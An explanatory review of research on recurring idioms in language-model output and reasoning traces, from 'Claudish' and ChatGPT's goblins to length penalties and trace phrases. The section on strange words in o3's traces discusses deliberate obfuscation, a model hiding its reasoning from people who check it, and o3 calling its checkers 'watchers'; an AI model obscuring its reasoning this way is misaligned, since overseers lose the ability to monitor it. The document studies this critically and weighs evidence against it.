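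*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that a base model, Llama 3.1, came closest to human writing overall. It warns that settings can affect the results, since on one group of features GPT-3.5 Turbo did very well at a temperature of 1 and very badly at 0. A researcher could therefore make that model seem closer to human prose, or further from it, by changing only the temperature.

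Reinhart and colleagues infer that instruction tuning introduces the differences, because each base model and its tuned version share their pretraining. They cannot say which part of the tuning is responsible, since the companies do not publish the details. The team wanted to see the comparison repeated on more models, according to Johndrow's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, a summary from Carnegie Mellon University. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found less varied grammar and vocabulary in newer instruction-tuned models than in older untuned ones, but either the models' age or their tuning could explain the difference.

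### Fourteen models in three settings

The models Reinhart studied are from 2024, before Claudish had a name, and counts for the newest models are scarce. In April 2026, Wu, Li and colleagues reported an index of verbal tics from 160,000 model responses in *The Rise of Verbal Tics in Large Language Models*. They have since rewritten the paper as a review with a new title. In that October version, they state that they collected no new responses and that all the figures come from the studies and company documents they cite. Readers may still come across the April index, but it is no longer usable as a finding.

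Clark and colleagues collected new text. They studied nine recent models (four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5) and five small open models from the Llama and Olmo families.

| Setting | Models | Text | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 120 conversations, up to 12 replies each | Film and television subtitles |
| Coding | 9 | 45 sessions finding and fixing bugs | StackExchange posts |
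| Essays | 14 | 980 essays on seven school assignments | 2,934 student essays |

In the chat and coding sessions, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the user, with instructions to write like an ordinary person. Every model therefore had the same kind of partner, though that partner's wording could have influenced some of the wording in the replies. The counts cover only the last message the model wrote in each turn, so they exclude reasoning traces and anything written between commands while coding.

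Clark and colleagues counted constructions that psychologists have linked to difficult reading, not particular phrases like "load-bearing". Three of these constructions are close to what people notice in Claudish.

The first pattern is an inanimate subject with a verb that normally needs a living subject, as in "this asymmetry bites". This is the partial actor of the previous section, in a form that a program can count. The second is the denominal verb, a noun used as a verb, as in "calendar it". The third is the rare word sequence, measured partly by counting pairs of neighbouring words that never occur in a large reference collection. In one example, Opus 5 wrote during a coding session that a test "was verified red", an expression it used four times in that conversation. For the first two patterns, a grammar program found candidates and an automated classifier selected which ones to count.

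All nine recent models used more inanimate subjects of this kind than the human writers did, and more rare word sequences. Sentences in which a file "says" something are therefore a good candidate for a model idiom shared by several companies' models.

But only the essays provide a human comparison for these constructions. Clark and colleagues did not score inanimate subjects or denominal verbs in the subtitles or the StackExchange posts, which they used to decide which word pairs were rare. The people in the comparison are therefore American pupils aged roughly 11 to 18 whose essays got one of the two highest marks. Adult journalists may well write "the policy ignores" more often than teenagers do. Nobody has yet compared Claude with programmers, whose jargon uses similar constructions.

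### The Japanese round trip

For coding and chat, the evidence on these constructions comes from translating model output into Japanese and back, which tests whether a model could have worded the same thing differently. In nearly all the recent models, rare word pairs, verbs made from nouns, and inanimate subjects treated as living things became rarer after the translation. Relative clauses without "that", such as "the job you hate", also became rarer, while those with "that" became more common, which suggests that the models tend to leave out optional words.

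Japanese is an awkward choice for one of these measures because it is less tolerant than English of inanimate subjects with verbs of action, so a translator has a reason to remove them whoever wrote the sentence. If translation alone caused the change, the small Llama models' text should have changed in the same way, but the effects there were small or absent. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because those models may have written few such sentences to begin with. Translating the student essays into Japanese and back would better show how many of these sentences ordinary human prose loses.

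The effects were generally smaller in the essays than in chat and coding. Clark and colleagues suggest that long exchanges may encourage compression, whereas an essay answers a single prompt. This fits the user's report that Claude's style gets denser the longer it works. Genre could also explain the difference, since a phrase like "verified red" would be out of place in a letter to a school principal even in a long conversation.

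### What changes within the Olmo family

Clark and colleagues tested three versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, each with 7 billion weights: a base model, an Instruct version for ordinary conversation and a Think version that writes a reasoning trace before it answers. The effects of the round trip were smallest in the base model, larger in Instruct and largest in Think. By this measure, Think had shifted about as far as the best closed models, which are presumably far larger and more capable.

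At first sight, this is the best evidence so far that the idioms are related to reasoning, because model size can't explain the rise and the version trained to reason uses the idioms most. The user who defended Claude's metaphors might say that they are more useful to a model that has more relations to keep track of.

The same rise could have at least two other causes. Training that rewards only correct answers may leave dense and peculiar wording uncorrected. Clark and colleagues favour an explanation of this type, and their length-penalty experiment tests part of it. Alternatively, if the example answers for Think came from a larger model with the same habits, Think would have learned those habits from them, as Qwen learned Llama's and Gemma's.

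The three Olmo versions also differ in too many respects to be compared as if they had received different amounts of the same training. They had different example answers and rewards, and only Think writes a trace first. The base model had no chat interface, so it wrote only essays, by continuing a document that ended with the word "Essay:". Because of a fault in the set-up, Think ran with a different background instruction from the other models. Clark and colleagues say that finding the cause would ideally mean following large models through post-training, which they could not do.

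How close a model seems to human writing also depends on which features are counted. In this experiment, Llama 3.1 Instruct is among the models closest to human writing on rare words and unusual verbs. In Reinhart and colleagues' count, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models are far from human writing because of their unusual use of participles and abstract nouns. The two studies cover overlapping model families, but their results differ with the features they count. A single scale from "writes like a person" to "writes like a machine" would hide this, as would a single account of how reasoning changes prose.

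### From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5

If a model's idioms help it work through a problem, a new version that uses fewer of them should perform worse in some way. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, allows a rough test. About two weeks later, Clark and colleagues tested it with the same procedure they had used for Opus 5. Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult constructions across chat, coding and essays. In eight of them the 95 per cent confidence intervals did not overlap. The comparisons share the same conversations and essays, so they are not independent, but the direction is fairly clear.

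*Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports a much larger count by the marketing agency Graphite, which compared articles by ten models and by human writers on 9,974 topics. Opus 5 used 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words. Opus 5.5 used 0.015, or about one in every 67,000 words, which is far below the human rate. But the number of "tells", which Graphite defines as features that appear more than twice as often as in human writing, fell by only 4 per cent, from 2,666 to 2,548.

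The two figures are compatible because the number of tells is a net total, in which new habits offset lost ones. Opus 5 wrote "is genuinely" 26 times as often as its successor, Opus 5.5, which writes "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 and "is especially helpful" 12 times as often. The total also counts a phrase used at twice the human rate the same as one used at a hundred times the human rate, so a model could use all its most overused phrases less often without losing many tells.

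Graphite also had Claude Opus 5 score the writing on 1,000 of the topics for "mannered prose". This is Anthropic's name for preferring metaphor or flourish to direct expression, so it is closer to Claudish than em dashes are. The score fell from 16.75 to 10.57, compared with 6.65 for the human writers. A model is a questionable judge of its own prose, and the result would be more convincing if human readers had agreed.

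Neither Graphite nor Clark and colleagues measured whether Opus 5.5 was better or worse at solving problems. Clark and colleagues saved the code changes from every bug-fixing session but reported no score for the repairs. Franzen calls Opus 5.5 Anthropic's new flagship and links to an earlier VentureBeat report that it beat Fable 5.1 on important tests of long, multi-step work. That makes a general loss of ability unlikely.

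If ability did not fall from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, then a model can perform at Opus 5's level without using as much metaphor and compressed grammar. This doesn't show that the metaphors never helped Opus 5, because Anthropic changed the whole model. Opus 5.5 may have lost something useful along with its metaphors and more than made up for it with other improvements.

Both counts cover only finished text written for a reader, so they don't show whether the wording also changed in the reasoning trace. Opus 5.5 might still write "the disk will not lie to you" in its trace and then rephrase it in plainer words for the user. If so, the drop would show that the style of an answer can change while the process behind it stays the same, which would make it harder to infer the process from the style.

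GPT-6 Astra makes it even harder to link capability with odd prose. Graphite measures how far a model's overall use of words diverges from that of the human writers. Of the two companies' new flagships, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.052, down from 0.064 for Opus 5, while OpenAI's Astra scored 0.109, up from 0.101 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gregory Druck, Graphite's chief AI officer, suspects that developers now train models to avoid well-known signs of AI writing. Graphite has no evidence showing which training decisions were responsible, but the near disappearance of one punctuation mark would fit his guess.

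A model's punctuation habits can also depend on the kind of text it is writing. *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments* reports a developer's search of his own conversation log, in which Opus 5 wrote double hyphens in code comments where Fable had written em dashes. The difference appeared even within a single session in which he switched from Fable to Opus 5 and changed nothing else. This is one person's log, but it holds the project and the earlier conversation fixed, which few other comparisons do. Yet Opus 5 used almost three em dashes per 1,000 words in Graphite's articles. Anyone who inferred something about its reasoning from those dashes would have to explain why the same reasoning doesn't produce them in code comments.

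A model's name does not always identify which version someone tested. Wu and colleagues record that Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and replaced it three days later, under the same name, with a version designed to repeat itself less. Two people could therefore count the model's phrases correctly in the same week and get different results.

A researcher with an open model could run a cleaner version of the Opus comparison. They would train one copy of the model on its own past replies, and another on the same replies with the metaphors and compressed grammar rewritten in plain English. Both copies would then attempt the same new problems. Since both would have had extra training, the main difference between them would be the wording of the replies they were trained on. If the plain copy solved as many problems as the other, the idioms were not noticeably helping the model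 solve them. If it solved fewer, the researcher would need to check whether this was because it had lost the phrases or because the rewriting had accidentally removed some information.

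## Training records and experiments that trace idioms to a cause

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how training records point to a cause for one of ChatGPT's stranger habits.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

The habit was putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into metaphors. OpenAI first saw it clearly in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff were checking for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked them to check for it too. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The staff did not find these increases especially alarming at the time. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates.

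GPT-5.4 brought an even larger increase, and this time the investigators noticed that the creatures were concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Choosing it put a set of instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation, telling the model to be playful with language and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. A general fashion for goblins on the internet would have raised the rate more evenly across personalities.

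The instructions alone could explain part of this, since a model told to be playful may well mention goblins. But mentions seemed to be increasing from one release to the next, so the investigators suspected the training. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to go through outputs from the model's reinforcement learning, and compared the scores of outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to outputs with either word in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit.

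That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so it didn't explain why other users were getting goblins too. The investigators tracked mentions during training, with and without the instructions, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that goblins appear in 1 in 100 Nerdy responses and 1 in 10,000 others. If both rates rise tenfold, they become 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. Goblins are still far more common in Nerdy responses, but people who never chose Nerdy begin to notice them.

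Reusing model outputs probably made the habit worse. Developers can reuse text that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as example answers in later training. OpenAI searched the example answers for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The company retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress these mentions.

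### Why a rewarded habit can look like a way of thinking

Someone who saw only ChatGPT's answers could have theorized that the model understood awkward problems as mischievous beings, a theory much like the one about Claude's descriptions of files as arguing. Goblins are small, hard to find and troublesome, so they are a decent metaphor for a bug. ChatGPT's metaphors also extended to a family of related creatures, which would fit that theory. One reader of the argument about Claude put ChatGPT's gremlins in the same category as Claude's metaphors.

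The training records suggest that the model uses creature metaphors because replies containing them tended to score higher for nerdiness. The metaphors' aptness and variety are consistent with this. A reward for playful writing would presumably be higher when a goblin fits the subject, and a reward for creature metaphors in general would also encourage trolls and raccoons. So a habit can be frequent, apt and inventive even if the model never relies on it to solve anything.

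The most direct test would be to train the same model again without the Nerdy reward and count how often it mentions goblins. OpenAI reports no such run. Goblin mentions rose similarly with and without the Nerdy instructions. That could be because the habit spread from Nerdy responses to all the others, or because some other part of the training was raising both rates. We can't tell these causes apart from the effect of the repairs, because OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data.

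It is also unclear which property of the replies earned the higher scores. Comparing outputs for the same task keeps the subject constant, but an output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the higher score may have been for that playfulness. A simple test would be to replace "goblin" with "problem" in a high-scoring reply and score it again. The reward also cannot explain the first uses of "goblin", because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already writes occasionally. OpenAI says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

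Despite these gaps, the evidence that training is the cause is much better here than for "load-bearing", where nobody outside Anthropic can identify a particular reward.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), an outside team, have since tested how a goblin habit spreads from one system prompt to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, they trained copies of two small open models on answers that always included the word "goblin". They trained each copy under one of 15 system prompts, then measured how often it mentioned goblins under that prompt and under others. They define the narrowness of the habit as the first rate minus the average of the other rates. A copy that mentions goblins in 90 per cent of its answers under the training prompt and 30 per cent on average under the others would score 60.

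The results varied widely with the training prompt. Copies trained with "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins almost everywhere, but training with a playful prompt gave a narrowness of 61.9. In general, a habit spread less if the training prompt moved the model's activations further from their usual state. Across goblins and three other behaviours, this distance correlated with narrowness at 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

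This fits the figures for ChatGPT quite well. A habit learned under Nerdy would mostly stay there, but enough would spread for other users to notice. Earlier training also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to answer under the playful prompt as it would with no prompt, the narrowness of the goblin habit fell to 51.3. But their models learned from example answers instead of a reward, and every example mentioned a goblin. The experiment makes it more believable that the habit spread from Nerdy, but it doesn't show how much of that spread the reward caused.

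### Words that human raters prefer

If the people who compare a model's replies during training tend to choose ones with certain words, the model will learn to use those words more.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, considered this explanation along with several others. They searched 26.7 million abstracts from the medical database PubMed for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024, excluding words like "omicron" whose rise had an obvious cause. They kept the words that ChatGPT-3.5 also used more than people did in abstracts. Twenty-one words passed both tests, including "delves", "underscores" and "surpasses".

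These words were far rarer in news, Wikipedia and scientific papers than in ChatGPT's abstracts. They weren't especially common in any national variety of English either, although some people had guessed that "delve" came from raters who speak Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward couldn't examine ChatGPT's training data, but their searches make it less likely that the model simply uses these words as often as they appear in that data.

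In a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward had the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue thousands of abstracts. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the tuned version used it 51.4 times, an increase of more than 8,000 per cent. That percentage is unreliable, because 0.6 per million in a collection of 2.3 million words is only one or two uses. The 814 words that were significantly more common in the tuned version's text are stronger evidence, and 813 of them were also more common in that text than in the real endings of the abstracts. Reinhart and colleagues likewise found that instruction tuning moves a model's style away from human prose.

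To test whether raters like the words that the tuned model favoured, Juzek and Ward made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar length and content. One abstract in each pair had many of these words, and the other had few. Most of the 400 people they recruited were in Africa, because companies often hire raters from poorer countries. After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4 per cent were for the abstract with more of the words.

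The result for "nuanced" fits the explanation badly. The word had the largest increase of any, but in pairs where it appeared, raters chose the abstract with more of the favoured words only 46.6 per cent of the time. Juzek and Ward think that raters may have noticed the word, as people seemed to notice "delve" in their first study, where they disliked abstracts that used it in the opening sentence. That is plausible, but if people now avoid words that they associate with AI, an experiment with today's participants can't reliably show what raters preferred when companies were training these models. Juzek and Ward also did not train a model on the raters' choices.

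Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. If so, "nuanced" in a model's answer is evidence of how its raters worked, but not necessarily of careful reasoning by the model.

### Habits passed on through text

GPT-5.5 probably learned to mention goblins partly from the text of earlier models, much as Llama and Gemma picked up ChatGPT's style in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. Kimi K3's resemblance to Claude may be another case, though cmart offers it only as an impression.

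Shared wording doesn't show which text came first. One Claude user counted 46 uses of "genuine" and "genuinely" in Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The user proposed that Claude overuses the word because its training rewarded replies that sounded like the document. Other users answered that an AI may have written much of the constitution, so the document could have got the word from the AI. Only Anthropic has the records that could show which explanation is right.

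A preference may pass from one model to another through text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). In the basic experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and train a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes picks cats.

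If this happened easily, removing every example with a creature in it wouldn't be enough to get rid of goblins, because the remaining text could still pass on the preference.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile in open models. It appeared when they used LoRA, a training method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them, but only if the addition was about the right size. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One set of student models, trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of their answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, and in 12.9 per cent when it was empty.

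Cloud and colleagues had found stronger and more consistent effects in OpenAI's models. Nief and colleagues couldn't check those results because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. For now, it is much safer to explain an inherited idiom as imitation of visible phrases than as the effect of hidden signals in unrelated text.

### Charging a model for every token

Mentioning goblins or using the word "delve" doesn't obviously make any task easier. Shorter wording does help when a model is penalized for using more tokens, and the second experiment by Clark and colleagues tested whether such a penalty changes how a model writes.

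They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with about 1.5 billion weights. They trained it by reinforcement learning to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. A description might give "he" as the agent, "mail" as the event, "the kids" as the recipient and "a book" as the thing sent. The model could answer "He mailed the kids a book" or "He mailed a book to the kids". Both are correct, but the first is one token shorter.

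The training items covered four choices of this kind. Besides the one about the book, the model could include or omit "that" in relative clauses ("the book the professor wrote") and after verbs such as "knew". The fourth choice, between "picked up the book" and "picked the book up", was a control in which both versions have the same length.

The reward for an answer y to a description x was

R(x, y) = c(x, y) f(y) − λ|y|

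Here c(x, y) is 1 if the sentence is correct, f(y) is 1 if the format is right, and each is 0 otherwise. |y| is the number of tokens, and λ is the length penalty per token, which Clark and colleagues varied from 0 to 0.1.

Suppose the sentence "She knew the answer was wrong." has 7 tokens, counting the full stop, so the version with "that" has 8. If λ is 0.03, the short version scores 1 − 0.21 = 0.79 and the long one scores 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. For each description, the procedure samples 16 answers and compares each score with the group's average. If half the answers are short and half are long, the average is 0.775, so each short answer is 0.015 above it and each long answer 0.015 below. The procedure then makes the short version slightly more probable and the long one slightly less, and repeats this kind of adjustment for 500 steps.

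Another setting, β, controls how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. The training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. The best balance between reward and drift multiplies the original odds of the short version against the long one by exp(λΔ/β), where Δ is the number of tokens saved.

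With λ at 0.03, β at 0.04 and one token saved, the odds of leaving out "that" increase by a factor of exp(0.75), or about 2.1. A model that originally left it out half the time would do so about 68 per cent of the time. With λ at 0.1, the figure would be about 92 per cent. If β is 0, the preference can keep growing for as long as training lasts.

By the same mathematics, the slight preference that Juzek and Ward measured could become a strong habit. A split of 52.4 to 47.6 per cent means odds of about 1.10. A standard way of turning choices into rewards sets the difference in reward to the logarithm of those odds, which is about 0.096. Dividing by a β of 0.04 gives 2.4, and exp(2.4) is about 11, so training could multiply the odds of the preferred wording over the alternative by about 11. Real training may not get that far, and β varies between companies, but a preference too weak for any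 single rater to notice could still have a large effect.

In the experiment, the model chose the short version more often as the penalty increased. The change was gradual with β at 0.04, but with β at 0, even the smallest penalty made the model leave out "that" in over 98 per cent of cases in both constructions it had trained on. People, by contrast, use both versions, and are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

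Clark and colleagues then tested constructions absent from the training by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two versions of each. The preference for omitting "that" carried over to "sure that" and "so that". Among four less similar constructions, it carried over only to the possessive, where the model came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house", and only without the KL term. The model's choice between active and passive sentences did not shift, nor did its choice between "to" and "in order to". The fourth construction, "all the cookies" against "all of the cookies", was a poor test because the original model already chose the shorter version almost every time.

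### From a small model to Claude

The experiment shows that a penalty on tokens can change a model's grammar even though nobody tells the model to write tersely. It is unclear whether this happened to Claude or GPT-5.6, because their developers don't publish the rewards they use. Clark and colleagues hypothesize that a limited context window, together with rewards for correct answers in mathematics and code, creates a similar pressure in large models. They also note that training on human preferences tends to reward longer answers, which would push a model in the opposite direction.

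The task also ruled out most of what people notice in Claudish. A sentence counted as correct only if it contained each phrase from the description word for word and kept the same verb, so a model couldn't have saved tokens with a metaphor even if a short one had been available. The experiment is therefore good evidence about omitted words but much weaker evidence about metaphors, such as disks that "will not lie to you". A version that accepted any sentence conveying the event could show whether metaphors become more common as the pressure to save tokens increases.

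### A reward for style and a cost on length

In runs with no length penalty and no KL term, the model still developed habits, but they depended on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training. The share of short versions ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across these runs. A reader given one of these models might notice that it never writes "that" and look for a reason, when the habit arose only by chance. With any length penalty, every run without the KL term ended with the same habit.

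Omitting "that" saves a token in any model, so models trained with a penalty on length should learn to do it independently. The goblins had no such connection with ChatGPT's tasks, and a reward that favoured pirates would presumably have produced pirates. An idiom can therefore be evidence of what a task demanded if it saves tokens, but if it only earned a higher score for style, it is evidence of how someone designed the score. Clark and colleagues found that recent models omit "that" in chat and coding, which is consistent with a penalty on length, though the models could also have learned the habit from each other's text.

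Even in the small Qwen model, where the cause of the habit is known, the wording doesn't establish which computation produces it. The model may have learned a general preference for brevity, or it may have learned mainly to avoid the token "that", which would explain why the habit carried over to "sure that" but not to "in order to". The shift in possessives is weak evidence for a preference for brevity, because the model's training also included changing "a gift to his wife" to "his wife a gift", a similar rearrangement. In either case, the model may represent an event exactly as it did before training and only describe it differently.

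## Recurring phrases in reasoning traces, and what happens when they are removed

A phrase is more likely to matter in a reasoning trace than in the final answer. If a model writes "Wait, I forgot the minus sign" halfway through a trace, that can affect every later line and then the answer. A phrase like "load-bearing" in the final answer comes too late to change much, because the model has usually settled the substance in its trace.

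The words may still have almost no effect on the network's computation. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that writing out the reasoning improves results, but the text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model.

In principle, the effect of a phrase is easy to define. Let q be the question, t the trace up to and including the phrase, t′ the same text without it, and a the correct answer. In both cases the model writes the rest of the trace itself. The effect of the phrase is then

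P(a | q, t) − P(a | q, t′)

To test whether a phrase affects the reasoning, an experimenter has to remove it and have the model regenerate the text that followed. If the experimenter deleted "Wait" but kept the correction after it, the answer would probably stay the same even if "Wait" had prompted the correction.

### Seven kinds of sentence opening

In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) examined 44,662 reasoning traces from 12 models that had answered questions in mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. They took the first three words of each sentence, such as "let me check", and kept the openings that contained only common words and occurred in at least 100 traces and at least three of the eight question sets. They used a small language model to turn each of the 5,464 remaining openings into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used a clustering program to sort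 the lists into seven groups, which they call operators.

The seven operators are initiating ("let me think"), grounding ("looking at"), constraining ("we need to"), inferring ("so the answer"), hypothesizing ("alternatively perhaps"), qualifying ("hmm") and backtracking ("wait no"). All appeared in every model. When other language models were given a description of each group and sorted new passages, their sorting matched the program's 70 to 76 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent by chance.

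Sorting sentences by their openings also produces some odd labels. In one trace, the program labeled "Therefore, the possible integer roots are the factors of −14" as hypothesizing and "Therefore, the only integer roots are 1 and −2" as qualifying, although both state conclusions.

A classifier correctly identified the model behind 79.9 per cent of traces, compared with 8.3 per cent expected from guessing. In their conference abstract, Lee and colleagues attribute this success to the distribution of operators alone. According to the full paper, the classifier also used 8,000 features from the wording of the openings, so it may have relied more on differences in wording, such as "hmm" rather than "but let me", than on differences in the order of steps.

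The classifier wrongly attributed 41 per cent of the traces from R1-Distill-Llama-70B to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and made the reverse mistake 29 per cent of the time. The two models began as different networks from different companies, but DeepSeek trained both on the output of its R1 model. Phrases in traces can therefore come from the training text, as Sun and colleagues found for answers.

### Predicting which attempts are correct

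Lee and colleagues also tried to predict from the operators whether an attempt would succeed. They compared correct and incorrect attempts at the same question and measured how often each method ranked the correct one higher. Guessing would give 0.5. A program given only the sequence of operators reached 0.701 overall and 0.801 on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Counting the sentences that began with "wait" gave about 0.60, and asking each model to judge its own trace gave 0.512.

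This result may reflect differences between models rather than the quality of the reasoning in each attempt. The attempts at each question came from 12 models of different ability, so a program that recognised the better models by their phrasing would also score above 0.5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model gets 90 per cent of its attempts right and another 50 per cent, and that they make equally many attempts. A program that always preferred the first model's attempts, and chose at random between two attempts by the same model, would score about 0.74 without having learned anything about whether a particular piece of reasoning was good.

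Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the operator frequencies partly capture habits of particular models. Their program scored 0.605 when given only the first tenth of each trace, as one would expect if some of its success came from identifying which model wrote the trace. A better test would compare a model's correct attempts only with its own incorrect ones.

On easy questions, which more than two-thirds of the models solved, correct traces had many more operators that were confident (such as inferring) than hesitant (such as backtracking). The gap was 44.2 percentage points, compared with 7.5 in incorrect traces. On hard questions, it was 30.4 points in correct traces and 34.9 in incorrect ones, a difference that chance could explain. Lee and colleagues infer that hesitation harms performance on easy problems, but a model could just as well write "hmm" because it is already having difficulty.

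Claude Sonnet 4.6 also classified 1,294 backtracking passages from traces on graduate-level science questions. Of these, 85.4 per cent rechecked a single calculation or fact, and only 1.6 per cent abandoned the current method. "Wait" therefore tends to introduce a small check and seldom a new approach. The classification used only the text, so it can't show whether the model had recalculated the step or just repeated the earlier result in the form of a check.

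### Many traces for one question

ReasonOps pools traces from hundreds of questions, while global chain-of-thought analysis uses about 1,000 traces from one model answering one question. Researchers cut these traces into short steps and group the steps that mean nearly the same thing, such as "1+2=3" and "2+1=3". Each group becomes a point in a graph, and an arrow joins two points if one step follows the other in some trace. A single trace is then a path through the graph. On six test questions, the average trace had 316 tokens but passed through only 33 points.

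To check that the graph kept useful information, the researchers cut traces off partway and had the model finish each one 150 times. They then used the graph to predict how often the model would reach the right answer, by finding complete traces that had followed a similar path. The predictions were about as good as those of Gemini 3 Pro after it had read 20 sample traces, but the standard was not high, since several simpler methods did worse than always predicting 50 per cent.

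A coarser version of the method groups steps by strategy. One question asks how many binary digits it takes to write the base-16 number 66666. A model can convert the number to decimal, get 419,430, and conclude that it needs 19 digits because the result lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹. Or it can count four binary digits for each of the five 6s and drop one leading zero, which also gives 19. Many traces switched back and forth between these strategies, and one trace switched four times.

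This can be consistent with the finding that models almost never abandon a method when they backtrack, because a model that uses a second method to check the first hasn't abandoned the first. The questions were also different.

The two methods also rely on different words. The researchers identified a strategy by searching for keywords particular to it, while Lee and colleagues deliberately excluded words tied to one subject. A stock opening like "let me check" shows roughly what kind of step comes next, but a reader needs the subject matter to know which strategy the model is using.

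Both methods describe the written procedure, such as converting to decimal, finding a power of two and then counting digits. The model may have reached 19 that way, but it may also have counted the digits within its layers, or recalled the number, and then written out a conventional derivation. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) similarly notes that earlier studies of traces mostly characterise the text, so it compares written operations with activations, as some studies of backtracking also do.

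### Strange words

Some traces contain much odder words than "wait". *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes traces from OpenAI's o3. In one, o3 writes "watchers" for the people who might be checking its work. Others collapse into repetitions of "vantage", "illusions" and "disclaim". 1a3orn offers six explanations, several of which could be true at once, and suggests evidence that could distinguish between them.

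| Explanation | How the strange words would arise | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Better language | They let the model reason more compactly, so training rewards them | Removing them lowers accuracy a lot |
| By-product | They happen to occur in successful traces, so training strengthens them along with the useful steps | Removing them lowers accuracy slightly or not at all |
| Context refresh | Filler separates the model from a line of thought in which it was stuck | They come in long blocks, and models that can use tools write fewer of them |
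| Deliberate obfuscation | The model hides its reasoning from people | They become more common when someone is likely to be checking |
| Natural drift | Nothing in the training keeps the language stable | Penalising them costs no accuracy |
| Conflicting habits | Two learned procedures interfere with each other | They appear mostly when a question combines subjects in an unusual way |

The evidence so far counts against deliberate obfuscation. On routine science puzzles, o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as people do. On puzzles about AI alignment, where it had more reason to expect a human reader, the ratio was lower, at 6,943. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gives another reason to doubt that the obfuscation is deliberate, because a model would need considerable control over its trace to consistently hide its reasoning there.

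Natural drift probably doesn't fully explain the mixing of languages in traces either. A comment on the typology quotes DeepSeek's report on R1, in which rewarding the model for keeping its trace in one language slightly reduced performance. If the mixing were only drift, stopping it should not have reduced performance.

Another comment quotes a report from Meta that supports the by-product explanation. Gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning, but it can increase later, when a few traces containing it happen to succeed.

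1a3orn suggests another test for the better-language explanation, which is whether the strange words follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, as words in human languages roughly do. If r is a word's rank from most to least common, its frequency should be close to

f(r) = C / (r + b)ᵃ

where a, b and C are constants fitted to the text. Unfortunately, a good fit would prove little. A monkey hitting letters and the space bar at random also produces "words" that come close to this law.

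The explanations may also apply at different times. A word could start as a by-product and become useful once the model had learned to rely on it. *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* similarly suggests that one training process could produce some models that ignore their gibberish and others that need it. Two experiments on removing strange words could then get different results, and both results could be correct.

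### Denser traces in Mythos 5

In October 2025, one researcher commented on the typology that, as far as he knew, Anthropic's models were the only ones without strange language in their traces. Eight months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 described Mythos 5's reasoning text as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, and as having more jargon.

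Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards, so the model known for Claudish in its answers also writes more densely in its traces. This makes it less likely that the model uses Claudish only when writing for users, although the jargon in its traces may differ from the jargon in its answers.

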